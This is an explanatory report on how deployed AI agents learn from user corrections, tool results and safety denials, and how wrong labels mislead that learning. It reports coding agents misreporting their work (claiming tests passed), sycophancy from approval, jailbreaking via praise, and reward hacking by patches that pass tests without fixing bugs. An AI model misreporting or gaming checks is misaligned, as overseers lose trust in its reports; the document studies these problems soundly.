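# Learning from user corrections, tool results and safety denials in deployed AI agents, and how wrong feedback misleads it

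## How a deployed agent learns from its own use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task. It might search a database, edit a file, send an email or move money, and it continues until the task is finished or something stops it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, the tools it can call and the written instructions it follows, all running in a loop. Companies now use agents in customer service, programming and office work, and every task leaves some evidence of how it went. A customer may complain or say thanks, a tool may return a result or an error, and a safety rule may block an action. Developers use this evidence to improve the agent, but it is sometimes wrong, and the agent then learns the wrong behavior.

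An agent can store what it learns in its weights or in its memory. The weights are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them, that determine which words and actions it produces. Training sets them, and in most products they then stay fixed while the agent is in use. The memory is text kept outside the model that the agent can look up while it works, such as notes about a customer, a rule drawn from an earlier failure, or a reusable procedure. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent's state before task t as a pair, (θ, M), where θ is the weights and M the memory. Learning is then any procedure that produces a new pair from the current one and the record of past tasks and the feedback on them. It may change θ, M or both.

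In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue for training the weights, comparing memory to an external notebook and a change in the weights to mastering a skill. But a person can open a notebook and cross out a wrong line, an advantage the comparison leaves out.

### From action to update

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer has returned a $60 lamp and wants a refund. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, calls the payment tool with an order number and an amount, and writes to tell her the refund is on its way.

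A *feedback signal* is an observable event that follows something the agent did, such as a user's reply, a tool's output, an error message or a change on the screen. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these next-state signals and trains agents on them. The shop's agent gets one from the payment tool within seconds. The customer may provide another a minute later, a week later or not at all.

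The system records the reaction and attaches it to the action that caused it. Errors can enter even at this step. *OpenClaw-RL* gives every request a session identifier, so that one user's complaint is not attached to another user's conversation, and it excludes the agent's housekeeping, such as organizing its memory, from the training data. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do professional work, warns that tool failures, inconsistent environments and long task histories can make the resulting rewards unreliable.

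Next, a *judge* turns the signal into a *label*, which is a verdict on the attempt (good, bad, or a score) that a training system can use. The judge can be a rule, a test suite, a person or another model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a very simple judge for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. A suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab. It counts as rejected if the programmer edits something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab, even if the programmer was only interrupted. Fin, a commercial customer-service agent from the company Intercom, uses a small language model to sort customers' replies into positive, negative or neither. In *OpenClaw-RL*, the judge is a separate language model that looks at an action and what came after it, votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and outputs the majority vote.

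The label is then used to change the agent. Changing the weights means *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce examples of good work. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes its own attempts, and each gets a score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts slightly more likely and low-scoring ones slightly less likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the usual cycle: sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a grader, update the weights, and repeat.

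OpenAI attaches two conditions. The model must already succeed at the task some of the time, because otherwise there are no good attempts to favour. The task should also be hard to guess, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. This second condition applies to every method in this field, because the update depends only on the score. Whatever the judge marks as good becomes more likely, even if it was marked good for a bad reason.

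A change to memory is faster, and people can read it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) do not change the weights. After each conversation, their agent sees the verdict on its work and writes one when–then rule, which it can search for in later conversations. For the shop, a rule might be "when the customer used a discount code, then refund the price paid, not the list price." If the agent knows only that it failed, it may write down what to avoid but not what to do instead, since it can't know that.

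Some systems also rewrite the agent's standing instructions. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform links records of live use to an optimizer that proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. Microsoft still labels the optimizer a preview.

The changed agent then serves the next customers, and the loop repeats. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their coding agent can get new weights every five hours. From the second round onward, the evidence comes from an agent that earlier labels have shaped, so a labelling mistake can affect which attempts the agent makes next and therefore which evidence the developers collect.

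### Three signals from a refund

Nobody has to check the *true outcome* in this loop, which is whether the task was done as it should have been, regardless of what anyone or anything reported. The shop cares about this outcome. For the lamp, it means that the customer was owed a refund under the shop's policy and received the right amount, once. The feedback signals are evidence of the true outcome, but each can be misleading.

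Say the customer writes "that's wrong". She may be right, because the agent refunded $40 instead of $60. She may also have checked her bank account too early. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, a documentation page from the large payment company Stripe, customers see a refund roughly five to ten business days after the shop issues it. Or she may be looking for a separate credit that will never appear, because if the shop refunds a charge soon after making it, the original charge may drop off the statement instead. Or she may have understood everything and be angry that the policy excludes postage. In the last three cases the agent did its job, but a judge that counts complaints will mark the attempt as bad.

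If the payment tool returns "success", this shows only that the payment system accepted the instruction, not that the agent picked the right order or that the customer was entitled to a refund. The money may not arrive either. For refunds sent by bank transfer, Stripe uses the status "succeeded" to mean that the money is *expected* to arrive. A bank that cannot process the refund sends it back, which can take up to 30 days. With direct debits, the shop also risks paying the customer twice if it issues a refund while the customer's bank is already disputing the same charge, and the tool can still report that refund as a success.

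The remaining signal is a *safety denial*, in which a rule blocks the agent's action. Suppose a customer wants $900 back for a sofa, and the shop's software blocks any refund above $500 until a member of staff approves it. OpenAI recommends that developers set up such safeguards by rating each tool on factors such as financial impact and whether its actions can be reversed. A high rating can then pause the agent for a check. The denial shows that the agent lacked the authority to pay, but the customer may well have been owed the money, and a supervisor may approve the payment an hour later. If the judge scores every denial as a failure, it will mark the agent down for a correct decision about a large refund, while an unjustified refund of $450 goes through without a denial.

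The signals can also contradict each other, as when the tool returns success for the lamp but the customer writes "that's wrong". Somebody has to decide in advance which signal the judge should follow, and no general rule is right every time.

### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A *false accept* is a failed attempt that it labels good, and a *false reject* is a successful attempt that it labels bad. Suppose the shop's judge calls a refund good whenever the payment tool returns success and the customer does not complain. Over 100 attempts the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

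| True outcome | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund handled correctly | 63 | 7 (false rejects) | 70 |
| Refund handled wrongly | 12 (false accepts) | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge labels 81 of 100 attempts correctly. Its *precision*, the share of attempts labelled good that really succeeded, matters more for learning. Here that is 63 out of 75, or 84%. The other 12 are failures that the agent will learn to repeat, and the labels don't distinguish them from the 63 successes.

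Precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. This judge accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures (the gap between those shares is the Youden index, which matters later). On a harder kind of request, say disputes over damaged goods, the agent might succeed only 20 times in 100. The same judge would then label 18 successes and 32 failures as good, and precision would fall to 36%. Most of what the agent would learn to repeat would be wrong, even though the judge's acceptance rates had not changed. This is a realistic worry, since Liu and colleagues describe the records of agents in real use as noisy and "rarely successful".

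The shop sees only the bottom row of the table, 75 good and 25 bad. To fill in the rest, someone has to find out what really happened to each refund in a sample, and for some of them that takes a month.

### Why developers want these signals anyway

Live use gives an agent a great many conversations to learn from. Fin resolves almost two million customer issues a week, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), and no company could pay people to grade that many conversations. The tasks are also real. Before release, developers train agents largely in simulated settings, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live use does have a drawback. An agent can try the same task repeatedly in a simulation, whereas Tan and colleagues assume that a deployed agent gets one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback on it.

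Tablan and colleagues measured how much an agent can gain from feedback by running agents through 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. The baseline agent could search the bank's policy documents but remembered nothing from one attempt to the next. With a memory built from a single right-or-wrong verdict per conversation, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the baseline. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. However, the verdicts came from the benchmark's own check of the bank's database, so they were free of error by design, and the agent met the same 97 tasks in every round. The shop can't count on error-free feedback or repeated requests.

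Companies are already training on such signals. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*, GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot. The policy covers Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out, but not business and enterprise customers. The data includes suggestions that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees, and it reports higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as a result. But acceptance is itself a feedback signal, and programmers can accept code that contains bugs, so higher acceptance rates are weaker evidence of better code than they seem.

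Fin's models are likewise trained on past conversations, with identifying details removed, and VentureBeat reported that Intercom built reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes". The definition of a resolution therefore matters. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists two kinds. A resolution is *confirmed* when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and *assumed* when the customer leaves without asking for a person or saying that the answer did not help. Assumed resolutions include customers who gave up as well as those who got what they came for.

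Fin also tracks how many customers start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution, which should catch some of the people who gave up. This measure would miss the customer with the lamp, who was told that her money was on its way. She has no reason to write again until it fails to arrive, a week or more after the 72-hour window has closed.

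## What user corrections and reactions reveal

Few people rate an agent's work, even when a product gives them a button for it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) name this as one reason good data on users' preferences is expensive in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Developers therefore also look at what users do anyway, such as editing a draft, rephrasing a request or leaving. The table shows invented examples of such reactions after the lamp refund and how a judge could misread them.

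| Reaction | Example | What may really have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | The customer clicks thumbs-down | The agent applied the returns policy correctly, and she dislikes the policy |
| Edit | An employee rewrites the agent's email before sending it | The employee fixed the tone and overlooked a wrong amount |
| Accepted suggestion | The employee sends the draft unchanged | The employee was in a hurry and did not read it |
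| Rephrased request | "I mean the lamp, not the lampshade" | Her first message was ambiguous |
| Stated correction | "I paid $60, not $40" | She has forgotten her discount code |
| Thanks | "Great, thank you!" | The money has not arrived yet |
| Silence | She closes the chat | She got what she needed, or she gave up |

Mouse movements and gaze are even fainter signals. Chang and her co-authors recorded both, using a webcam to track gaze, as 59 crowd workers read a model's answers. Adding this data to a model that predicts people's preferences raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%.

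Users of coding agents react often and in words. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. Users of one agent, Claude Code, pushed back on 45.7% of its turns and interrupted another 4.5%. What counts as pushing back is partly a matter of definition. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) labels users' messages "corrected", "interrupted", "redirected" or "none". It uses "none" for messages that give the next step or add information the agent could not have had, and "corrected" for questions that cast doubt on one of the agent's choices, however polite they are.

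Corrections carry information about quality. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user works with different coding agents, the better agents received far fewer corrections. But the number of corrections can rank agents correctly over many tasks and still be wrong about any one task, and training uses corrections as labels for individual tasks.

### From the true outcome to the label

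Three more steps separate the true outcome from the label: what the user could see of the outcome, what she believed about it, and what she said or did. Each transition can introduce an error.

Users judge best when they can watch the work. Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* studies an almost ideal case, a 3D game in which a person and an agent collected cards together. The person typed instructions, watched the agent carry them out and could press a good or bad button at any moment. The researchers checked the resulting rewards for 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% were wrong. After 11 rounds of training on such feedback, the agent carried out instructions correctly 15.4 percentage points more often. Even so, users reacted with a delay, which the researchers corrected for by subtracting 0.2 seconds, and only 63.1% of the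 agent's actions received any feedback. Because people often wait to see where a turn leads before they judge it, the researchers also credited later feedback to earlier moves, which raised the share to 82.2% without increasing the error rate.

Most work hides more than a card game does. Baumann and colleagues looked at "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the developer finally saves to the project. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output in these sessions, against 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Yet an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded work and 0.15 in the shared work. A judge that counts kept code as good code would rank the two the wrong way round on security. The researchers themselves warn that a higher survival rate may only reflect less scrutiny.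 (Later experiments measured the harm of training on users who can't see the outcome at all.)

What a user believes depends partly on what the agent tells her. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) separates visible failures, which the user notices and reacts to, from invisible ones, where she may even thank the system for a wrong answer. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) uses Potts and Sudhof's term "Confidence Trap" for a common pattern in which the system states something false with great certainty and the user accepts it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by announcing that tests had passed when they had not. This figure covers only the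 false reports that developers caught. A developer who believes a false report has no reason to object, so training on approval can favor confident claims and flattery, a problem known as sycophancy.

Users also sometimes say things they don't believe, such as praise meant to steer an agent. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing models. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read these requests and found users praising the model for answering improper ones. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise as encouragement. A judge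 that counts thanks as success would reward the model for complying with such requests.

The last error comes from the judge itself. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback in whole conversations that people had already annotated. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. When it also had to tell praise from complaint, only about 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. Two human annotators agreed fairly well, so the task isn't hopeless. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on how finely they had to sort the messages.

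Newer models read better, but their output still needs checking. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract 29,896 episodes, then used the same model to check whether the quoted evidence supported each claim. Only 53.9% of the episodes passed. The researchers had reviewed 100 of the early records and found two recurring mistakes. The model reported a problem when the agent had departed from a standard of good behavior that the model itself had supplied, although the developer had not minded. It also attributed failures to the agent when they depended on files or tool results missing from the log. After the second pass, human experts accepted 93% of a sample of 200.

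These losses compound. Suppose each of the four transitions correctly conveys 90% of good news and 90% of bad news. Each then has a Youden index of 0.8 (90% minus 10%). If every step depends only on the one before it, the indices multiply, and the whole chain has an index of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A perfect judge would raise this only to 0.51, because a judge reading the user's messages can't recover what the user never saw.

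### Facts, preferences and changed requests

A sincere correction that the judge reads correctly may still be a bad lesson for the agent. For example, a customer who tells the shop "I paid $60, not $40" is stating a fact that the shop can look up. "Please keep your emails shorter" states a preference. "Actually, could I have store credit instead?" changes the request, so the agent did nothing wrong by preparing a bank refund. In all three cases the customer wants something different from what the agent produced, so a simple judge may label every attempt as bad.

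Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, estimated how much feedback applies beyond the user who gave it. They extracted critical remarks from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It classified only 47.9% as generally helpful in this way. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the classifications and agreed with 86.1%. In the paper's example of a remark that wouldn't help everyone, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If a developer trained on that remark, later users might get vegan recipes they didn't want when they ask for pasta.

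Every user shares the model's weights, so a correction of fact can reasonably change them, but a preference fits better in a memory that belongs to the person who expressed it. Even there, an agent can easily learn the wrong preference. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues give the example of a user who turns a summary about farming into short bullet points. She might want bullet points always, only for summaries, or only today. The researchers point out that such preferences depend on context and can change over time, and that an edit doesn't state the preference behind it. Their agent has to infer one from a history of edits.

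Changes of mind are fairly rare among programmers. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer", someone who changes the goal partway through, in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions. Unclear requests are more common. Tang and colleagues traced 15.36% of their episodes to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. In one, a developer who wanted separate pages to click through asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more content as the user scrolls.

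It is hard to say what an agent should learn from that. The developer did not get what they needed, but labeling the finished page "bad" would teach the agent to avoid infinite scrolling, which the next developer to use the same word may want. A better lesson might be to ask first, which Claude Code did in only about 3% of turns in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied.

### Who speaks up and who stays silent

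Tang and colleagues found that developers object in the chat when an agent breaks an explicit instruction or does more than they asked. When it makes a small coding mistake, they often fix it in their editor, which leaves no trace in the log. Training data taken from the logs would therefore include too few small bugs relative to broken instructions. The logs also don't show whether anyone solved the problem in 90.67% of the episodes, since people report failures more readily than they confirm successes.

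Some users leave with their goal unmet and never signal that anything went wrong. *A paradox of AI fluency* also lists this pattern, which it calls the "Walkaway". In the sessions Baumann and colleagues captured, a model rated success at 73.2 out of 100 on average. They calculated that if abandoned sessions missing from their data made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

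The bigger problem for learning is that some users report failures less often than others. Suppose the shop's agent fails equally often with business customers and first-time shoppers, but business customers complain about half of the failures and first-time shoppers about a tenth (again, invented numbers). Five out of six complaints then come from businesses. An agent trained on the complaints would mostly learn to fix businesses' problems, and if the shop counted silence as success, the agent would also learn to repeat most of its failures with first-time shoppers. This is a *systematic error* because the labels are wrong more often for one recognizable kind of request, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

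Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. An approval from a beginner who checks every step is therefore different evidence from an expert's automatic approval, even though both look the same in a log.

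Both large coding studies have a similar bias, because the developers in them had chosen to make their session logs public. These developers are probably early adopters, and the figures may not apply to private company projects. They are even less likely to apply to customers returning products.

### What an edit shows

An edit contains more information than a complaint because it includes a version the user liked better. That version may still have flaws, since people usually fix what bothers them most and leave the rest. An employee who corrects the amount in a refund email may leave a clumsy second paragraph unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning on the edited email would teach the agent to write the clumsy paragraph too.

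Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, assume only that the edited text is better than the draft. In coactive learning, each edit becomes a comparison, and training makes the edited version more likely relative to the draft. Let R measure how good the user finds a text, and let y be the agent's draft, ȳ the edited version and y* the best possible answer. An edit is "α-informative" if

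R(ȳ) − R(y) ≥ α × [R(y*) − R(y)]

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the draft is worth 50 points, the best answer 90 and the edited version 60, the edit has gained 10 of the 40 points available, and α is 0.25. Users sometimes make a text worse, so the full condition subtracts a slack term, ξ, from the right-hand side to allow for edits that fall short.

From this, Tucker and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent's drafts fall below the best possible answers on average. The shortfall is at most the average slack plus the average loss of the method that learns to rank drafts against edits, all divided by α. The guarantee is therefore weaker when edits improve drafts only slightly (a small α), but it still holds, and the agent doesn't need to know α. Bad edits weaken it more lastingly, because the ranking loss can shrink as the agent sees more examples, but the slack term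 doesn't shrink if users keep making texts worse at the same rate.

In one experiment, an agent learned to write better summaries even when the "user" rewrote only the last five tokens (pieces of words) of each draft. In a test on film reviews, it kept improving even though about 40% of the comparisons were wrong. However, the editor was a language model whose scores also defined what counted as better. The errors also had no common cause, whereas real employees might all misread the same returns rule and repeatedly give the agent the same wrong edit.

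R measures what the user wants, not the true outcome. An employee might think the sentence saying that postage is not refundable sounds unfriendly, and delete it. Her edit improves the email by her standard but misleads the customer.

This method has nothing to compare after two common reactions. When a user accepts a draft unchanged, there is no edited version, and the user may not have read the draft. When a developer deletes code, there is no better version to compare it with. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the agents' code remained in the saved project, and developers deleted most of the rest instead of rewriting it.

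### Does learning from complaints work?

In Liu and colleagues' annotated conversations, feedback made up more than half of users' messages in later turns. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The model had refused the request in fewer than 3% of cases, whether or not the user complained, so most complaints were about poor answers rather than refusals.

The researchers collected requests that had led to a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of new answers. For one set they gave it only the original request, and for the other they added the original answer and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per setting. For comparison, they trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests, and tried a method called KTO, which makes answers that drew praise more likely and answers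 that drew complaints less likely.

They tested the results on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the grader for both. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people. WildBench has 1,024 real requests, of which the researchers used 500, and they are longer and harder. These are the scores after training on WildChat (higher is better):

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
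| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as plain labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but much worse ones on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS produced a similar pattern, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either. In the three rows with new answers, much of Mistral's improvement comes from copying the stronger model that wrote them rather than from feedback.

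Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Lessons from complaints may help only with easy questions. Or the difference may come from how clearly people write. WildBench requests tend to be precise, and a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may stop following precise instructions closely. I think the second explanation resembles the vegan pasta example, because in both the model learns to assume wishes that the next user doesn't have.

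Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback helps but automatic graders don't detect the improvement. Without doing any training, they gave a model an answer that a user had criticized and asked it to revise the answer, with or without the user's criticism. A second model then judged whether the revision resolved the problem. On 1,000 real cases, the larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) resolved 89% of the issues with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller one (Qwen3-8B) resolved 53% with it and 26% without.

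They then showed a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of revisions, one written with feedback and one without, and asked which was better. The judge did not see the feedback, and it mostly chose the revisions written without it. The researchers narrowed the comparison to cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, so that there was a right choice. The judge made that choice in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. One reason is that a model without a specific complaint to address tends to polish the wording and layout, which the judge favors. Another is that models share weaknesses. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the problem unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had also needed the feedback.

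The 89% figure depends on a model's judgment of whether an issue was resolved. On real conversations, that model agreed only weakly with a human annotator (kappa 0.24). Tang and colleagues note that kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are "yes", so this may overstate the disagreement. The test also favors feedback by design, because it asks whether the revision did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions was written with that information. If the user was mistaken, following her feedback still counts as resolving the issue, and a judge that chose the other answer was right.

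The researchers' second experiment avoids most of this problem. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted errors in them, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Because the errors were planted, the complaints were known to be correct, and the resolution verdicts matched human ones well, with a kappa of 0.81. Feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 49.2% to 80.8%. A bare "wrong" added only 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller, which suggests that a thumbs-down is worth much less than a stated correction. The judge's blind spot was smaller but still present. It picked the repaired answer in 54.6% of the larger model's decisive cases and 80.9% of the smaller one's.

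The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues had also used a model to grade answers side by side, and the answers that used the complaint won only 19% of the time on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When the grader was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. Both groups observed that an automatic grader undervalues a corrected answer if it isn't given the complaint, but they disagree about whether the feedback or the grader was at fault.

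Grader error can't fully explain the training results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and training on complaints helped on one of them. It may explain part of them, since the judge does worst on problems that models find hard, and WildBench is the harder benchmark. But the papers also measure different things. Repairing an answer for the person who complained is easier than improving answers for other people, and a model can do the first without doing the second. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without first removing personal preferences, and their detector often mistook ordinary messages for complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded more than half of the feedback before they began. They expect their result to hold in training too, but to show this they would have to train on the filtered complaints and grade the outcome with something other than a model's judgment, such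 as questions with known answers.

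## What a tool's success or failure shows

Agents get a tool result after almost every action, usually within seconds, so tool results are far more plentiful than users' reactions. Developers already rely on automatic checks for training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on this kind of training.

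What a success shows depends on what the tool tested. The table lists tests from weakest to strongest, with invented examples.

| What the signal tests | False accept | False reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The call was well formed | The refund call has a valid order number, but for the wrong order | The agent leaves out a field, gets an error, corrects the call and pays the right amount |
| The program ran without error | A script meant to email 50 customers finishes, but its filter matched nobody | The refund goes through, then the connection drops and the tool returns a timeout |
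| The tests passed | New refund code ignores discount codes, which no test covers | Correct code fails because a test expects a function name that the task never mentioned |
| The final state of the database is right | The agent should have explained why a refund was impossible, but said nothing and changed nothing | The agent's note on the order has a full stop that the expected note lacks |
| The result still stands weeks later | The customer never notices that she got $40 instead of $60 | The shop deletes correct code because it has stopped selling lamps |

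The signal in each row is closer to the true outcome than the one above it, but usually takes more effort to check. The rows are ordered by what each signal tests, so a badly made check can still be less reliable than a good one higher up.

Even simple checks of tool calls go wrong. The benchmark BFCL compares an agent's calls, and the state of a simulated system, with the expected ones. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 200 of BFCL's verdicts and disagreed with 40. Some disagreements were about punctuation. In others, the benchmark had stopped the agent before the agent could correct its mistake.

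### Scoring the final state

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, closely resembles the refund example. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent talks to it, looks up records and changes them under a written policy. Each task has a reference solution, which is a list of tool calls that would satisfy the request.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a scorer that takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it, resets the database, runs the reference solution and compares the two results. The scorer also checks that the agent's messages contain certain strings, such as a price. An agent can't pass by announcing a refund it never made, but it can look things up in any order.

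But some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and an agent can pass them by doing nothing because the right outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

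Vaghasiya's team also reviewed 112 verdicts from a newer version, τ²-bench, and found eight false rejects and three false accepts. In one false accept, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent passed her to a human without starting either return. In one false reject, a customer was canceling two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The scorer required the string "1628", a total that included reservations she was canceling, so the agent failed even though the database and all five expected tool calls were right.

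Answer-key mistakes like this one are common. Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page. It excludes tasks with wrong keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, or ambiguous requests. Sierra has since corrected many of the expected actions, often after outside audits.

A scorer can also check the wrong state. τ-bench's scorer leaves the reference solution in the database when it finishes. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, but Chen's software scored each conversation again afterwards, so it checked the reference solution instead of the agent's work. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 conversations. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.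 A shop could make a similar mistake by checking an order after an employee had fixed it.

Nobody has written a reference solution for a live request, so the shop can only check conditions that any correct refund must meet, such as that the amount equals the price paid and that each returned item has one refund. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, around such conditions. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were false rejects. However, the benchmark had only 70 tasks, each with its own conditions, and checks that have to fit every request a shop receives will probably miss more.

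### Answer checkers and tests

An answer checker compares an agent's final answer with a reference answer. It mostly errs by rejecting correct answers that are written differently from the reference, such as "0.5" for "1/2". In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the source of Gupta and Joshi's main figures, Huang and colleagues tested checkers built from fixed rules. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the correct ones. In *TinyV* (2026), Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct.

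A checker's settings strongly affect whether it accepts a correct answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations of widely used checkers on the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The paper also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

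A language model accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. On one set of mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

According to the survey, tests written by people also mostly err by accepting wrong programs. A test runs a program on a few chosen inputs, and the program may be wrong on all the others. HumanEval is a well-known set of short programming exercises. When Liu, Xia and colleagues gave it 80 times as many tests in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. But adding tests can introduce false rejects. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that passed the original tests of another exercise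 set, MBPP, but failed an extended version, and found that only about half were wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is closer to an agent's real work. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the code, then writes a code change (a patch) that must pass tests the agent hasn't seen. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passes. That figure comes from the first version of Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4% (11 of 49 tasks), because on three of the original 14 tasks the supposedly wrong patch was the real fix.

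Rajan's attacker was a language model that saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the real fix. It tried to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. One patch set encryption options only for the exact file names in the test. A newer model succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, or 32.0% when it could not see the real fix. These figures measure how often a model can pass the tests with a wrong patch when it is trying to. An agent that is trying to fix the bug will submit fewer wrong patches.

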